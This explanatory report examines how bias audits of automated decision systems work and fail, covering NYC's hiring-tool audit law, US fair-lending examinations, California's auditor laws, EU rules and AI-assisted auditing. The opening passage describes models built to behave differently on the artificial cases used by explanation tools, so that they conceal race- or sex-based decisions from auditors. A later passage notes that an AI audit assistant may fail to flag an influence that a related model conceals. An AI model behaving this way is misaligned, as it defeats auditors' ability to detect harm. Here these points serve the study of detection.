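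Rule of Thumb has a clearer advantage against models built to deceive explanation tools. Rawal and colleagues tested it on models that decided by race or sex but behaved differently on the artificial cases that SHAP and LIME generate. In nine of ten experiments, SHAP or LIME ranked the decisive trait first for at most 5% of people. Rule of Thumb did so for more than 89% in every experiment, because it doesn't use artificial cases. The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, on deliberately simple models.

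Rule of Thumb could suit a regulator that has a bank's past decisions but is not allowed to query the model. It can also include traits that the model did not use, such as ethnicity, which may reveal that the model used a proxy for them. However, it would not have solved an auditor's main difficulty in the health case. Black patients there had slightly higher average scores than white patients, so adding race to the analysis would not have revealed the bias unless the auditor had also thought to add measures of illness.

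### Which audits become public

These cases are a poor basis for estimating what share of automated decision systems is unfair, because researchers and journalists have more reason to publish an audit that finds discrimination than one that finds none. If 100 teams tested 100 fair systems with 95% confidence intervals, about five would find a gap by chance, and those five would be the most likely to be published. Chance is unlikely to explain the main findings here, though, since the health algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias on millions of patients and journalists independently reproduced Amsterdam's first result.

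The systems that outsiders get to examine may also be better than average, because organisations with more to hide probably refuse access more often. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model file. Amsterdam opened its files on a project it had designed to be fair, and X chose what to publish. Other systems have never been examined at all. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias.

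The auditors were also unusual. Lighthouse Reports spent two years pursuing the training data, model file and code for its welfare investigation, and Obermeyer and colleagues combined medical knowledge with data that few outsiders see. Their success shows what a skilled and patient team can find, but it does not show that such a team was necessary. ProPublica's main comparison, for example, needed only counts and percentages once the journalists had matched the records. These cases also do not show how often an ordinary auditor, with a few weeks and a client's budget, would miss the same problems. Audits required by law, such as those of hiring tools in New York City, are less subject to this selection because they must be done whatever they find.

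## New York City's bias-audit law as a test of routine auditing

New York City's Local Law 144 was meant to make auditing routine. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain hiring software to have it audited independently every year. The auditor compares how the software treats people of different sexes and races, which is about as simple as a fairness audit can be. This makes the law a good test of how useful ordinary audits are when the mathematics is easy.

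### What the law requires and what it leaves out

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score or classify candidates for a job or promotion, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), describes the employer's main duties. Before using a tool, an employer must have an audit less than a year old and publish a summary of the results. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

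The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The ratio compares groups' selection rates if the tool selects candidates, or the share of each group that scores above the median if the tool scores them.

The law sets no minimum ratio, whereas federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The law also does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit does not have to cover age, disability or pregnancy, and nobody has to explain an individual decision. The auditor does not have to check validity, meaning whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would do very well, since its ratios in a large sample would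 be close to 1.

The median is a poor cutoff for many employers. Suppose a tool scores 100 people from each of two groups, and 50 from each group score above the median. The ratio of the two groups' rates is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them come from one group and four from the other, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25. For this reason, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring gaps across the whole range of scores.

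Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 1,999 people, which is large enough to measure a selection rate to within about 2 percentage points. In a pool of 500, the auditor has to report on a group of ten, even though a large difference in selection rates could be due to chance in a group that small.

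### Passing overall and failing job by job

A tool can pass an audit of all its decisions and fail in every job it is used for. In this invented example, one employer uses the same tool to fill two jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 for group B |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 for group A |
| Both jobs | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

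Pooling can also make a tool look worse than it is. If one group applies mostly for the jobs that are hardest to get, the pooled figures can show a gap even if the ratio in each job is 1, as with the combined counts of the debt charity and the trade association.

The city's guidance allows an audit to combine data from several employers, even if they used the tool for different types of jobs. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the law defines a bias audit as assessing a tool's impact by job category as well as by sex and race. The minimum calculations listed in the guidance do not include job category.

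Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found that pooling hid gaps in real hiring decisions. The hiring-software company pymetrics gave them data on 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model then recommended or rejected each applicant.

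Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest ratio, between the rates for Black and white people, was therefore 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

The researchers then tested each position separately, counting it as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. By this standard, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. Without the correction, the figures were 17.6% and 8.5%. About a quarter of all applications from Black people went to positions with adverse impact against them. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the rate of the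 most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

Grouping the positions by occupation still hid most of this. The ratios fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. The company had also tried to remove bias from each model it produced, but its precautions were not enough.

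The study does not directly test New York's audits, because its data end before the city began enforcing the law, many of the applicants lived in other countries, and about 60% had not stated their race. It also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so it could not show whether an employer could justify a particular gap. But it gives good reason to distrust a pooled ratio. A simple remedy is to repeat the calculation for each position, which an auditor can do with the job titles as long as enough people applied.

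Auditing one tool at a time can also miss applicants who are rejected everywhere they apply, because one employer's records don't show what happened at the others. Among people who applied to ten positions, pymetrics models rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

### Few employers published an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking what the students found and contacting the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

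The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that theirs was not covered. Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially" assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score a weight of 40%, and the CV and interview 30% each, needs an audit. If it weighted all three equally, it wouldn't need one, provided the score never overruled the rest. Outsiders can't see these weights. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because the absence of an audit doesn't show whether the employer is complying.

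Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Avoiding the tools may not help applicants, since human screeners can be biased too, as in Amsterdam, and the law does not require audits of them.

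Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting all year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could serve as evidence in one. Several auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues describe an employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

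Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Employers may have kept bad results private, which could explain the difference, but Wright and colleagues could not prove that this had happened.

### What the published audits contained

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers or auditors had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

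In this larger sample, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386, because each report contains many ratios. The earlier reports had about 30 each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and scattered at random, about half of such reports will contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio in a small group is weak evidence of discrimination. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women as a whole.

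Missing data is a bigger problem, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest selection rate a group could have had:

lowest possible rate = members selected / (known members + all applicants whose group is unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and another 60 applicants did not state their sex. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 50/160, or 31%, and their impact ratio would be 0.63 instead of 1. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits that gave the necessary numbers could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

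The guidance forbids auditors from inferring people's race or sex to fill such gaps. An auditor without enough real data may use test data instead, and the city has set no requirements for that data. Test data appeared in 16% of the reports. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results had no clear connection to how the tool treats real people.

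Some audits contained basic errors or broke the rules. The law compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of audits had at least one that did. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. For 62% of audits, the researchers could not tell which job the tool was used for, so a reader could not check for the problem that Bommasani and colleagues found.

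Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses. The rules on pooling data may permit this, but an applicant to one of these companies could not tell how much of the data came from that company.

### What the auditors found difficult

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. They describe the audit as "technically straightforward", but getting the data was hard. The law places its duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records, so auditors had to persuade vendors to share them despite the vendors' worries about trade secrets or sensitive data. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party". Non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also got in the way.

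Some clients did not record sex or ethnicity and believed this made bias impossible. One had no data on sex and assumed an even split between men and women because the national population is roughly even. Other auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, despite the ban. Some employers had another department do the audit and considered it independent, although the city's guidance excludes anyone who works for the employer.

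Auditors also had a lot of freedom in choosing the data. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". A more expert auditor would be better at picking such rows, and a reader of the published summary would have trouble noticing. Under the guidance, a summary should explain why the auditor limited the data, but this helps only if someone at the city reads the summaries critically.

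### The city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department had not consulted the city's technology office or used its own enforcement workbook in judging these cases.

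Timko and Schmidt give more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, though they write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. The potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. A careful reader with a copy of the rules could find many such problems without seeing the software.

The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The percentage is imprecise because there were only 12 test calls, according to a technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. According to the same post, the department received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. By comparison, the department's *Worker Protection Metrics*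 lists 2,494 complaints in 2025 under its worker protection laws. Workers usually know when an employer has denied them time off, but applicants may never learn that software rejected them and so have nothing to complain about.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's office disagreed. It found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. Either way, the department needed no special power to read reports that employers had already published.

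The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to consult the technology office, review audits more thoroughly and monitor whether employers renew them each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the state auditors had identified.

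WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department's enforcement has since become more aggressive in general, with more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. A new data research division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. The division plans to analyze wages and working hours. It could presumably check impact ratios too, but it is unclear whether the city will use it for hiring tools.

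### Expertise or legal design

The law failed mostly because of how the city designed and enforced it. An auditor with a doctorate in machine learning would have had the same trouble getting records from a vendor, and could not have audited an employer that had decided the law did not apply. Better auditors might have made employers less willing to publish, because those auditors would have found more low impact ratios.

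Lack of skill caused some of the problems, but the missing skills were not advanced. The auditors who compared groups with the wrong baseline needed to read the definition more carefully. Those who pooled unrelated jobs needed to know that regulators assess adverse impact job by job under American employment law. The department's problem was less a shortage of expertise than a failure to use the expertise the city already had. A register of auditors, like California's, might exclude the least competent, but it would not give the others better data.

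Several changes to the law would help more. Wright and colleagues suggest covering every tool that reduces applicants' data to a simple score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to a public collection and register a valid audit before using a tool. Groves and colleagues would place duties on vendors as well as employers. Federal discrimination law may already be moving toward duties for vendors. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that a judge has ruled that the software company Workday can be treated as an employer, because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do.

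Even with these changes, employers would still choose and pay their auditors. A city examiner who could demand records from any large employer, as bank supervisors can from banks, would not depend on the employer's choice of auditor or on complaints from applicants. For the basic comparison, the examiner would need the job each applicant applied for and the applicant's sex, race and result, and could do the calculation in a spreadsheet.

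Local Law 144 does not require auditors to investigate a low ratio. Doing so would take more expertise, because an examiner would have to judge whether the tool predicts performance in that job and whether another model would work as well with a smaller gap. Bommasani and colleagues could not answer either question about pymetrics, even with millions of applications.

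## What auditors and examiners need to know: interviews, surveys and qualification rules

Finding out why an impact ratio is low, and whether the company can justify it, takes several kinds of knowledge besides arithmetic.

### The parts of expertise

| Kind of knowledge | What an auditor uses it for | Case that depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Measuring a gap, allowing for chance and missing data | New York audits that lacked some applicants' race or sex |
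| Machine learning | Examining a model's internals, building a fairer alternative | Hiring models whose activations revealed race |
| Law | Choosing the groups, the measure and the acceptable justifications | New York audits that pooled unrelated jobs |
| Knowledge of the field | Noticing a wrong target or a misleading input | The hospital score that predicted cost instead of illness |
| Investigation | Getting records and checking that they are complete | Rotterdam's welfare model, which took a year of negotiation |

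A team can divide this work among its members. Auditors need machine learning less often than statistics, but they need much more expertise in it when they do, because they can't learn how to neutralise race inside a neural network during an audit. Knowledge of the field where the system is used is the hardest to replace with a procedure. For example, an auditor could not have learned from a standard test that medical spending was a poor measure of illness.

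Some questions require both technical and legal knowledge. For example, whether a bank could have used a fairer model depends on what other models can do and on how much accuracy the law requires the bank to give up.

### Fair-lending examinations in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in credit in the United States. For decades, American fair-lending law has required lenders to avoid both disparate treatment, which means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact, which means using a rule that disadvantages a group without a legitimate business need. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside specialists and regulators about how lenders apply these rules to their models.

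The main difference between lending oversight and New York's hiring law is supervision. Examiners from agencies such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) routinely inspect lenders and can direct them to fix problems, while the federal agency that handles employment discrimination acts almost entirely on complaints.

Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a unit responsible for fair lending. The lender usually ranks its models by risk first, and those that approve loans or set prices get the closest review. Reviewers then consider whether each input has an intuitive link to creditworthiness and measure how closely it tracks race or another protected characteristic. A former regulator described lists of red inputs that modellers may not use, yellow ones that need more analysis, and green ones with a clear and defensible link to credit. The district input used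 by the invented bank would probably be yellow or red, and a reviewer could classify it without seeing an explanation of any refusal.

The riskiest models are also tested on their outcomes, using measures such as the impact ratio and the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. Some lenders use an easier test. One lender compares the default rates its model predicts for Black and white borrowers with past default rates, and treats the model as low-risk if the predicted gap between the two groups is no wider than the past gap. But past default rates cover only people who received loans, perhaps on unequal terms, so a model can pass this test and still repeat old discrimination.

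### Estimating race from a name and an address

Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally have no record of their applicants' race. Many estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial mix of people with a given surname and the places where each group lives:

chance of belonging to group r = P(r, given the surname) × P(living in this area, given r) / the sum of the same product over all groups

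Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 30% to group B. An applicant with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to one in 10,000 members of group A and four in 10,000 members of group B. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood share gives a ratio of 0.7 to 1.2, so the applicant has a 63% chance of belonging to group B.

The formula is simple, but the result is easy to misuse. Suppose 100 applicants each have an 80% probability of belonging to a minority, another 100 each have a 20% probability, and these probabilities are accurate. In both sets, the bank approves 40% of minority applicants and 60% of the others, so it approves 44 people from the first set and 56 from the second. An analyst who weights each decision by these probabilities gets approval rates of 46.4% for the minority and 53.6% for the others. The estimated gap is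 about 7 percentage points, while the true gap is 20.

If the bank's decisions depended only on surname and address, the same calculation would give the correct gap. The examiner therefore has to know something about how the bank decides before relying on the estimate. Software can compute the chances, but recognising this problem takes a statistician or someone well trained in the method.

### The search for a fairer model

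When a test reveals a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory algorithm, one that predicts about as well with a smaller disparity. Most interviewees said their companies did this by removing one input at a time and retraining the model. That can work for a small model, but when a model has hundreds of correlated inputs, the remaining ones can make up for the one removed. Several interviewees considered the method outdated. A few described lenders that build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the original's.

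Executives then decide whether to use the fairer model. The fair-lending unit advises them, but they can reject its advice and accept the legal risk. Many refuse to give up any predictive performance, which some lenders measure with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS):

KS = the largest difference, over all cutoffs, between the share of defaulters and the share of other borrowers who score below the cutoff

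If 70% of defaulters and 20% of other borrowers score below a cutoff, and no other cutoff separates them better, the KS is 0.5. One adviser had dealt with modellers who would reject a fairer model if its KS was 0.49 instead of 0.5. But with 1,000 defaulters in the test data, the 70% figure alone has a margin of error of almost 3 points, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance. The adviser also pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. An examiner could raise either objection without knowing advanced machine learning.

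Legal caution makes the technical work harder. Many lenders keep racial data from the people who build models because they fear that using it would count as disparate treatment. One engineer said modellers would learn that they had to change a model but could not see the analysis showing what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, and limits how many times they can run it so they can't reconstruct the racial data by trial and error. At a third company, engineers use the data only to choose among finished models, with the lawyers' approval. Black and colleagues disagree that the law rules out any use of demographic data in building a model. Lenders that believe it does often stay with weaker methods, so a fair-lending team benefits greatly from having someone who understands both the law and the models.

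### Why the lenders did the work

Interviewees gave examinations most of the credit. A lawyer at one lender said the company worried more about regulators than about lawsuits "because we go through fair lending exams all the time." Another lawyer said a fair-lending team used each new settlement to persuade colleagues to raise their standards. In insurance, by contrast, one outside specialist saw no regular testing for bias and did not expect any unless the law required it.

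The same pressure also limited the work. According to one engineer, companies mostly tested for race and sex because regulators had accepted this, though the law protects other characteristics too. Regulators had given little guidance on methods, and another engineer doubted that any two institutions they had seen tested their models and searched for alternatives in exactly the same way. One lender often did not test ordinary models built on standard credit data, partly because its staff were unsure what they would change.

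The lenders' programmes are the strongest evidence that ordinary institutions can sustain oversight of automated decisions. They have lasted for decades, cover decisions about large numbers of people, and don't depend on a few exceptional researchers. The lenders' own employees do most of the technical work, and examiners review it. But interviewees had reasons to describe their programmes favourably, and none came from a smaller institution. Black and colleagues also did not measure whether the programmes made lending fairer.

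The interviews also don't establish how skilled the examiners were, though they offer some indirect evidence. Black and colleagues included a question about agencies' capacity for fairness testing in their interview guide for regulators, but they report no finding on it. Before an examination, a lender often prepares a memo that lists the model's inputs, performance and test results, along with any fairer alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. One engineer said that many lenders mainly wanted their search for fairer alternatives to satisfy the regulator. An examiner has to know what a serious search involves to tell it from a token one. The former regulator said that companies rarely went beyond removing or changing inputs. The former regulator also doubted that profit alone justified refusing any loss of performance, but accepted that businesses make such judgments. Weak searches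 therefore seem to have passed examination, though unclear law could explain this just as well as a lack of skill.

The programmes also depend on politics. The CFPB first told its staff not to pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. After the interviews, it finalised a rule removing liability for disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the 1974 act. Lenders may still face lawsuits, because courts have consistently held that the act itself prohibits disparate impact, but the interviewees had said examinations mattered more to them than lawsuits. An examiner who can measure a gap in approval rates can do little with that skill if the agency no longer treats the gap as a reason to act.

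### What auditors lack

Auditors outside banking have less guidance. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 survey of the field by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, found that the available standards for evaluating AI systems were minimal at best, according to *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026). Schiff and colleagues later found that auditors were converging on the EU's AI Act and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk management framework. Both are too broad to specify which loan decisions an auditor should compare or how large a gap to accept.

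Raji and colleagues compared audits in other fields, and accrediting auditors is only one part of the system they describe. They also consider who chooses the target, who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor may inspect, and what happens to the findings. A qualified auditor who depends on the company for access and future business can still produce a poor audit. The interviews with New York's auditors support putting these conditions ahead of accreditation, since the auditors complained mainly about getting data from vendors.

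Kim and colleagues tried to give auditors a more concrete method. Their prototype covers a system from the first idea to monitoring in use. It consists of a chart of who is responsible for what, questions for each person, a grading scheme and a report template. An assessor grades both the process and its results on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The overall verdict can also be that the assessor did not have enough access to judge, an option that might have been useful in New York's published summaries.

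The researchers tried the prototype on two tools, interviewing four people about a private company's tool for labelling documents and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. At the company, they learned that managers had pushed for the tool largely to show that the business was doing something with AI. One designer described the result as "something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user had wanted information on how the model affected people but had no way to get it. An assessor who asks good questions can uncover such problems with little knowledge of machine learning.

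But Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data or performance results, so their trials could not have revealed a gap between groups. They also ran the trials themselves, and the company had already retired its tool. The research sponsors included the accountancy firm PwC, which has a commercial interest in assurance.

Six people with experience in auditing or governance commented on the prototype after a ten-minute presentation. Two expected few errors. Three others thought that differences in assessors' skills or judgment, or uncertainty about what information they would need, could lead to errors, and one of them warned that the errors could be "quite severe" for a high-risk system. In the housing trial, one user struggled with the questions and doubted that people seeking housing would understand them at all. Assessors therefore also need to be able to rephrase technical questions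 without changing what they are meant to find out, a skill that a course on machine learning would not teach.

### California's rules for AI auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. The first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a covered audit, which the law defines as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

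The law has detailed rules on independence. Auditors may not review their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the matter under audit. The rule on competence is much more general. The people assigned to an audit must together have the knowledge and skills it requires, including any specialised expertise. This sensibly allows a statistician and a lawyer to combine their skills, but nobody has to pass an exam. Auditors list any relevant certifications and describe their procedures, and the law does not require the agency to test their skill before registering them.

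Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and competence by following their own profession's standards. These cover professional competence in general, so a licence doesn't show that an accountant understands machine learning. The agency may add competence standards for other auditors, which could later include an exam. For now, it can investigate when someone reports a violation. New York's reliance on complaints suggests that such a system will catch few incompetent auditors unless someone outside the audited company can see their work.

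The second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), covers expertise in more detail. By January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit their qualifications and proposed methods, and the agency must consider whether they have staff with "sufficient technical expertise". This could become a real test of skill, depending on what the agency decides is sufficient. The organizations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the result.

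Sen. Jerry McNerney's office stresses that the scheme is voluntary, so no company has to hire a designated organisation. An earlier version, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have created a state commission to write standards for assessing the AI systems themselves, but the signed law does not. By contrast, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of major developers of advanced AI, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). It does not require audits of every bank or employer that uses a scoring model.

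### International and European rules

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to organisations that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's policies and procedures for handling AI. ISO (2025) describes it as ensuring that these certifiers work competently and rigorously. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) also refers to specific competence criteria for the certifiers' staff, so the standard covers skill as well as independence. But the certificate concerns a company's procedures, which can be sound even when a model is biased, as in Amsterdam.

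Article 70 of the EU's AI Act has the broadest list of skills, but it applies to public authorities, not private auditors. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. Staff must also know the relevant standards and law. The list covers much of what a good team needs, but it does not mention knowledge of lending, hiring or welfare.

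Each government must reassess its authorities' competence and resources every year, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact*. This requires governments to employ skilled people, but it doesn't test whether those people can find a biased model. It also depends on governments designating the authorities, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most member states were behind schedule in doing so one week before the deadline of 2 August 2025.

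### Standard tests and shared specialists

Regulators can reduce the need for experts by prescribing a test. A 2014 CFPB paper indicated that lenders could use BISG, which gave many of them a tacit way to test for racial disparities without collecting data on race. Several interviewees also wanted the CFPB to state how much performance a lender should sacrifice for a fairer model, which would have settled many arguments inside companies.

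A fixed test can also keep auditors from trying other methods. If the CFPB had required lenders to remove one input at a time, the lenders that compare thousands of models might never have started doing so. A test can also leave out the most important comparison, even when a highly technical institution runs it. Raji and colleagues recount that NIST regularly tested facial recognition software but for years did not measure differences between demographic groups. Gender Shades, an outside audit, drew attention to the problem. NIST then found in 2019 that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

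Agencies can also share specialists. A regulator that examines a few complicated models a year doesn't need its own expert in neural networks if it can borrow one. The Netherlands Court of Audit keeps technical staff who work on systems from many ministries. For private auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting, consortia and certificates for particular specialities. Raji and colleagues mention a 2022 US bill that would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 more staff to address its lack of capacity.

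Sharing expertise works only if the agency asks for help, which New York's department failed to do. A general inspector therefore needs either enough knowledge to recognise when a case needs a specialist, or a rule that refers such cases automatically. A sensible rule might cover every model with an impact ratio below 0.8 and every model whose owner can't supply complete records.

### Audits by AI systems

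AI systems can already do part of an auditor's technical work. Arcuschin and colleagues built a program that searches for hidden influences on decisions. It found 34 of 40 planted biases, which is consistent with a true detection rate of about 71% to 93%. Bekavac and Mayer used Claude to trace X's code, though they checked its findings themselves. Specialists designed both projects.

Language models have done less well at judging bias directly, as in research on hate speech classifiers. This suggests giving AI systems tasks whose results someone can check, such as writing test cases or locating a piece of code, before relying on their judgments.

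Such tools will probably reduce the need for programming and machine learning expertise more than the need for other kinds. A program has no legal authority to decide which influences a lender may take into account, and it can't compel a vendor to hand over its records. The auditor also has to watch for weaknesses that the tool shares with the system under audit. If the company's hiring model and the auditor's assistant are versions of the same language model, the assistant may fail to suggest an influence that the hiring model conceals.

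Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures where feasible, partly so that auditors can monitor systems continuously. If a bank retrains its credit model every week, for example, a program could repeat the same comparisons after each update. They also propose using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly with auditors. This could widen access, but the auditor would have to trust the summary. If the audited company ran the summarising program, the auditor would need a way to check at least some summaries against the original documents.

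### Weak audits and false assurance

The main objection to relying on less expert auditors is that a bad audit can be worse than none. A company may use a favourable report to discourage further questions, and customers or judges may take it as proof. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed 100% accuracy for all demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Even a sound result would not have answered the legal objections to how the company collected its photographs. Raji and colleagues also cite audits of companies' environmental and social performance, where vague standards have let auditors approve practices without improving them.

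A hypothetical example shows how much an audit's quality matters. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 systems are unfair, and a weak audit passes 95% of the fair systems and 60% of the unfair ones. Then 665 fair and 180 unfair systems pass, so 21% of the systems that pass are unfair. A better audit that passes the same share of fair systems but only 10% of the unfair ones would let through 30 unfair systems, about 4% of those that pass. The weak audit still provides some information, since the share of unfair systems falls from 30% to 21%, but it misleads anyone who treats its pass as equivalent to one from the better audit.

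Readers usually can't tell the two apart, because nobody publishes how often auditors miss problems. A regulator could estimate this by giving auditors test systems with known biases, as researchers do with explanation methods. None of California's competence provisions requires such testing, although it would measure an auditor's skill more directly than a list of certificates.

Readers can also misunderstand a good audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators in *AB 1405* (2025), its analysis of an early version of the register law, that ProPublica's findings on COMPAS suggested that race alone significantly influenced the score. That was the part of ProPublica's work that later researchers could not confirm. The analysis also records a warning from the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules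 of professional conduct and sufficient resources. The committee responded that many auditing firms already existed, largely because of New York's law. Given the errors in New York's published audits, the number of firms is little evidence of their quality.

Some of the California provisions could limit the damage. Under SB 813, a court may consider an audit that followed a recognised standard but may not treat it as conclusive. AB 1405 requires auditors to list the matters they did not assess and any serious gaps in the evidence or access they had. An honest list would help a reader judge how far to trust a pass, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company it audited.
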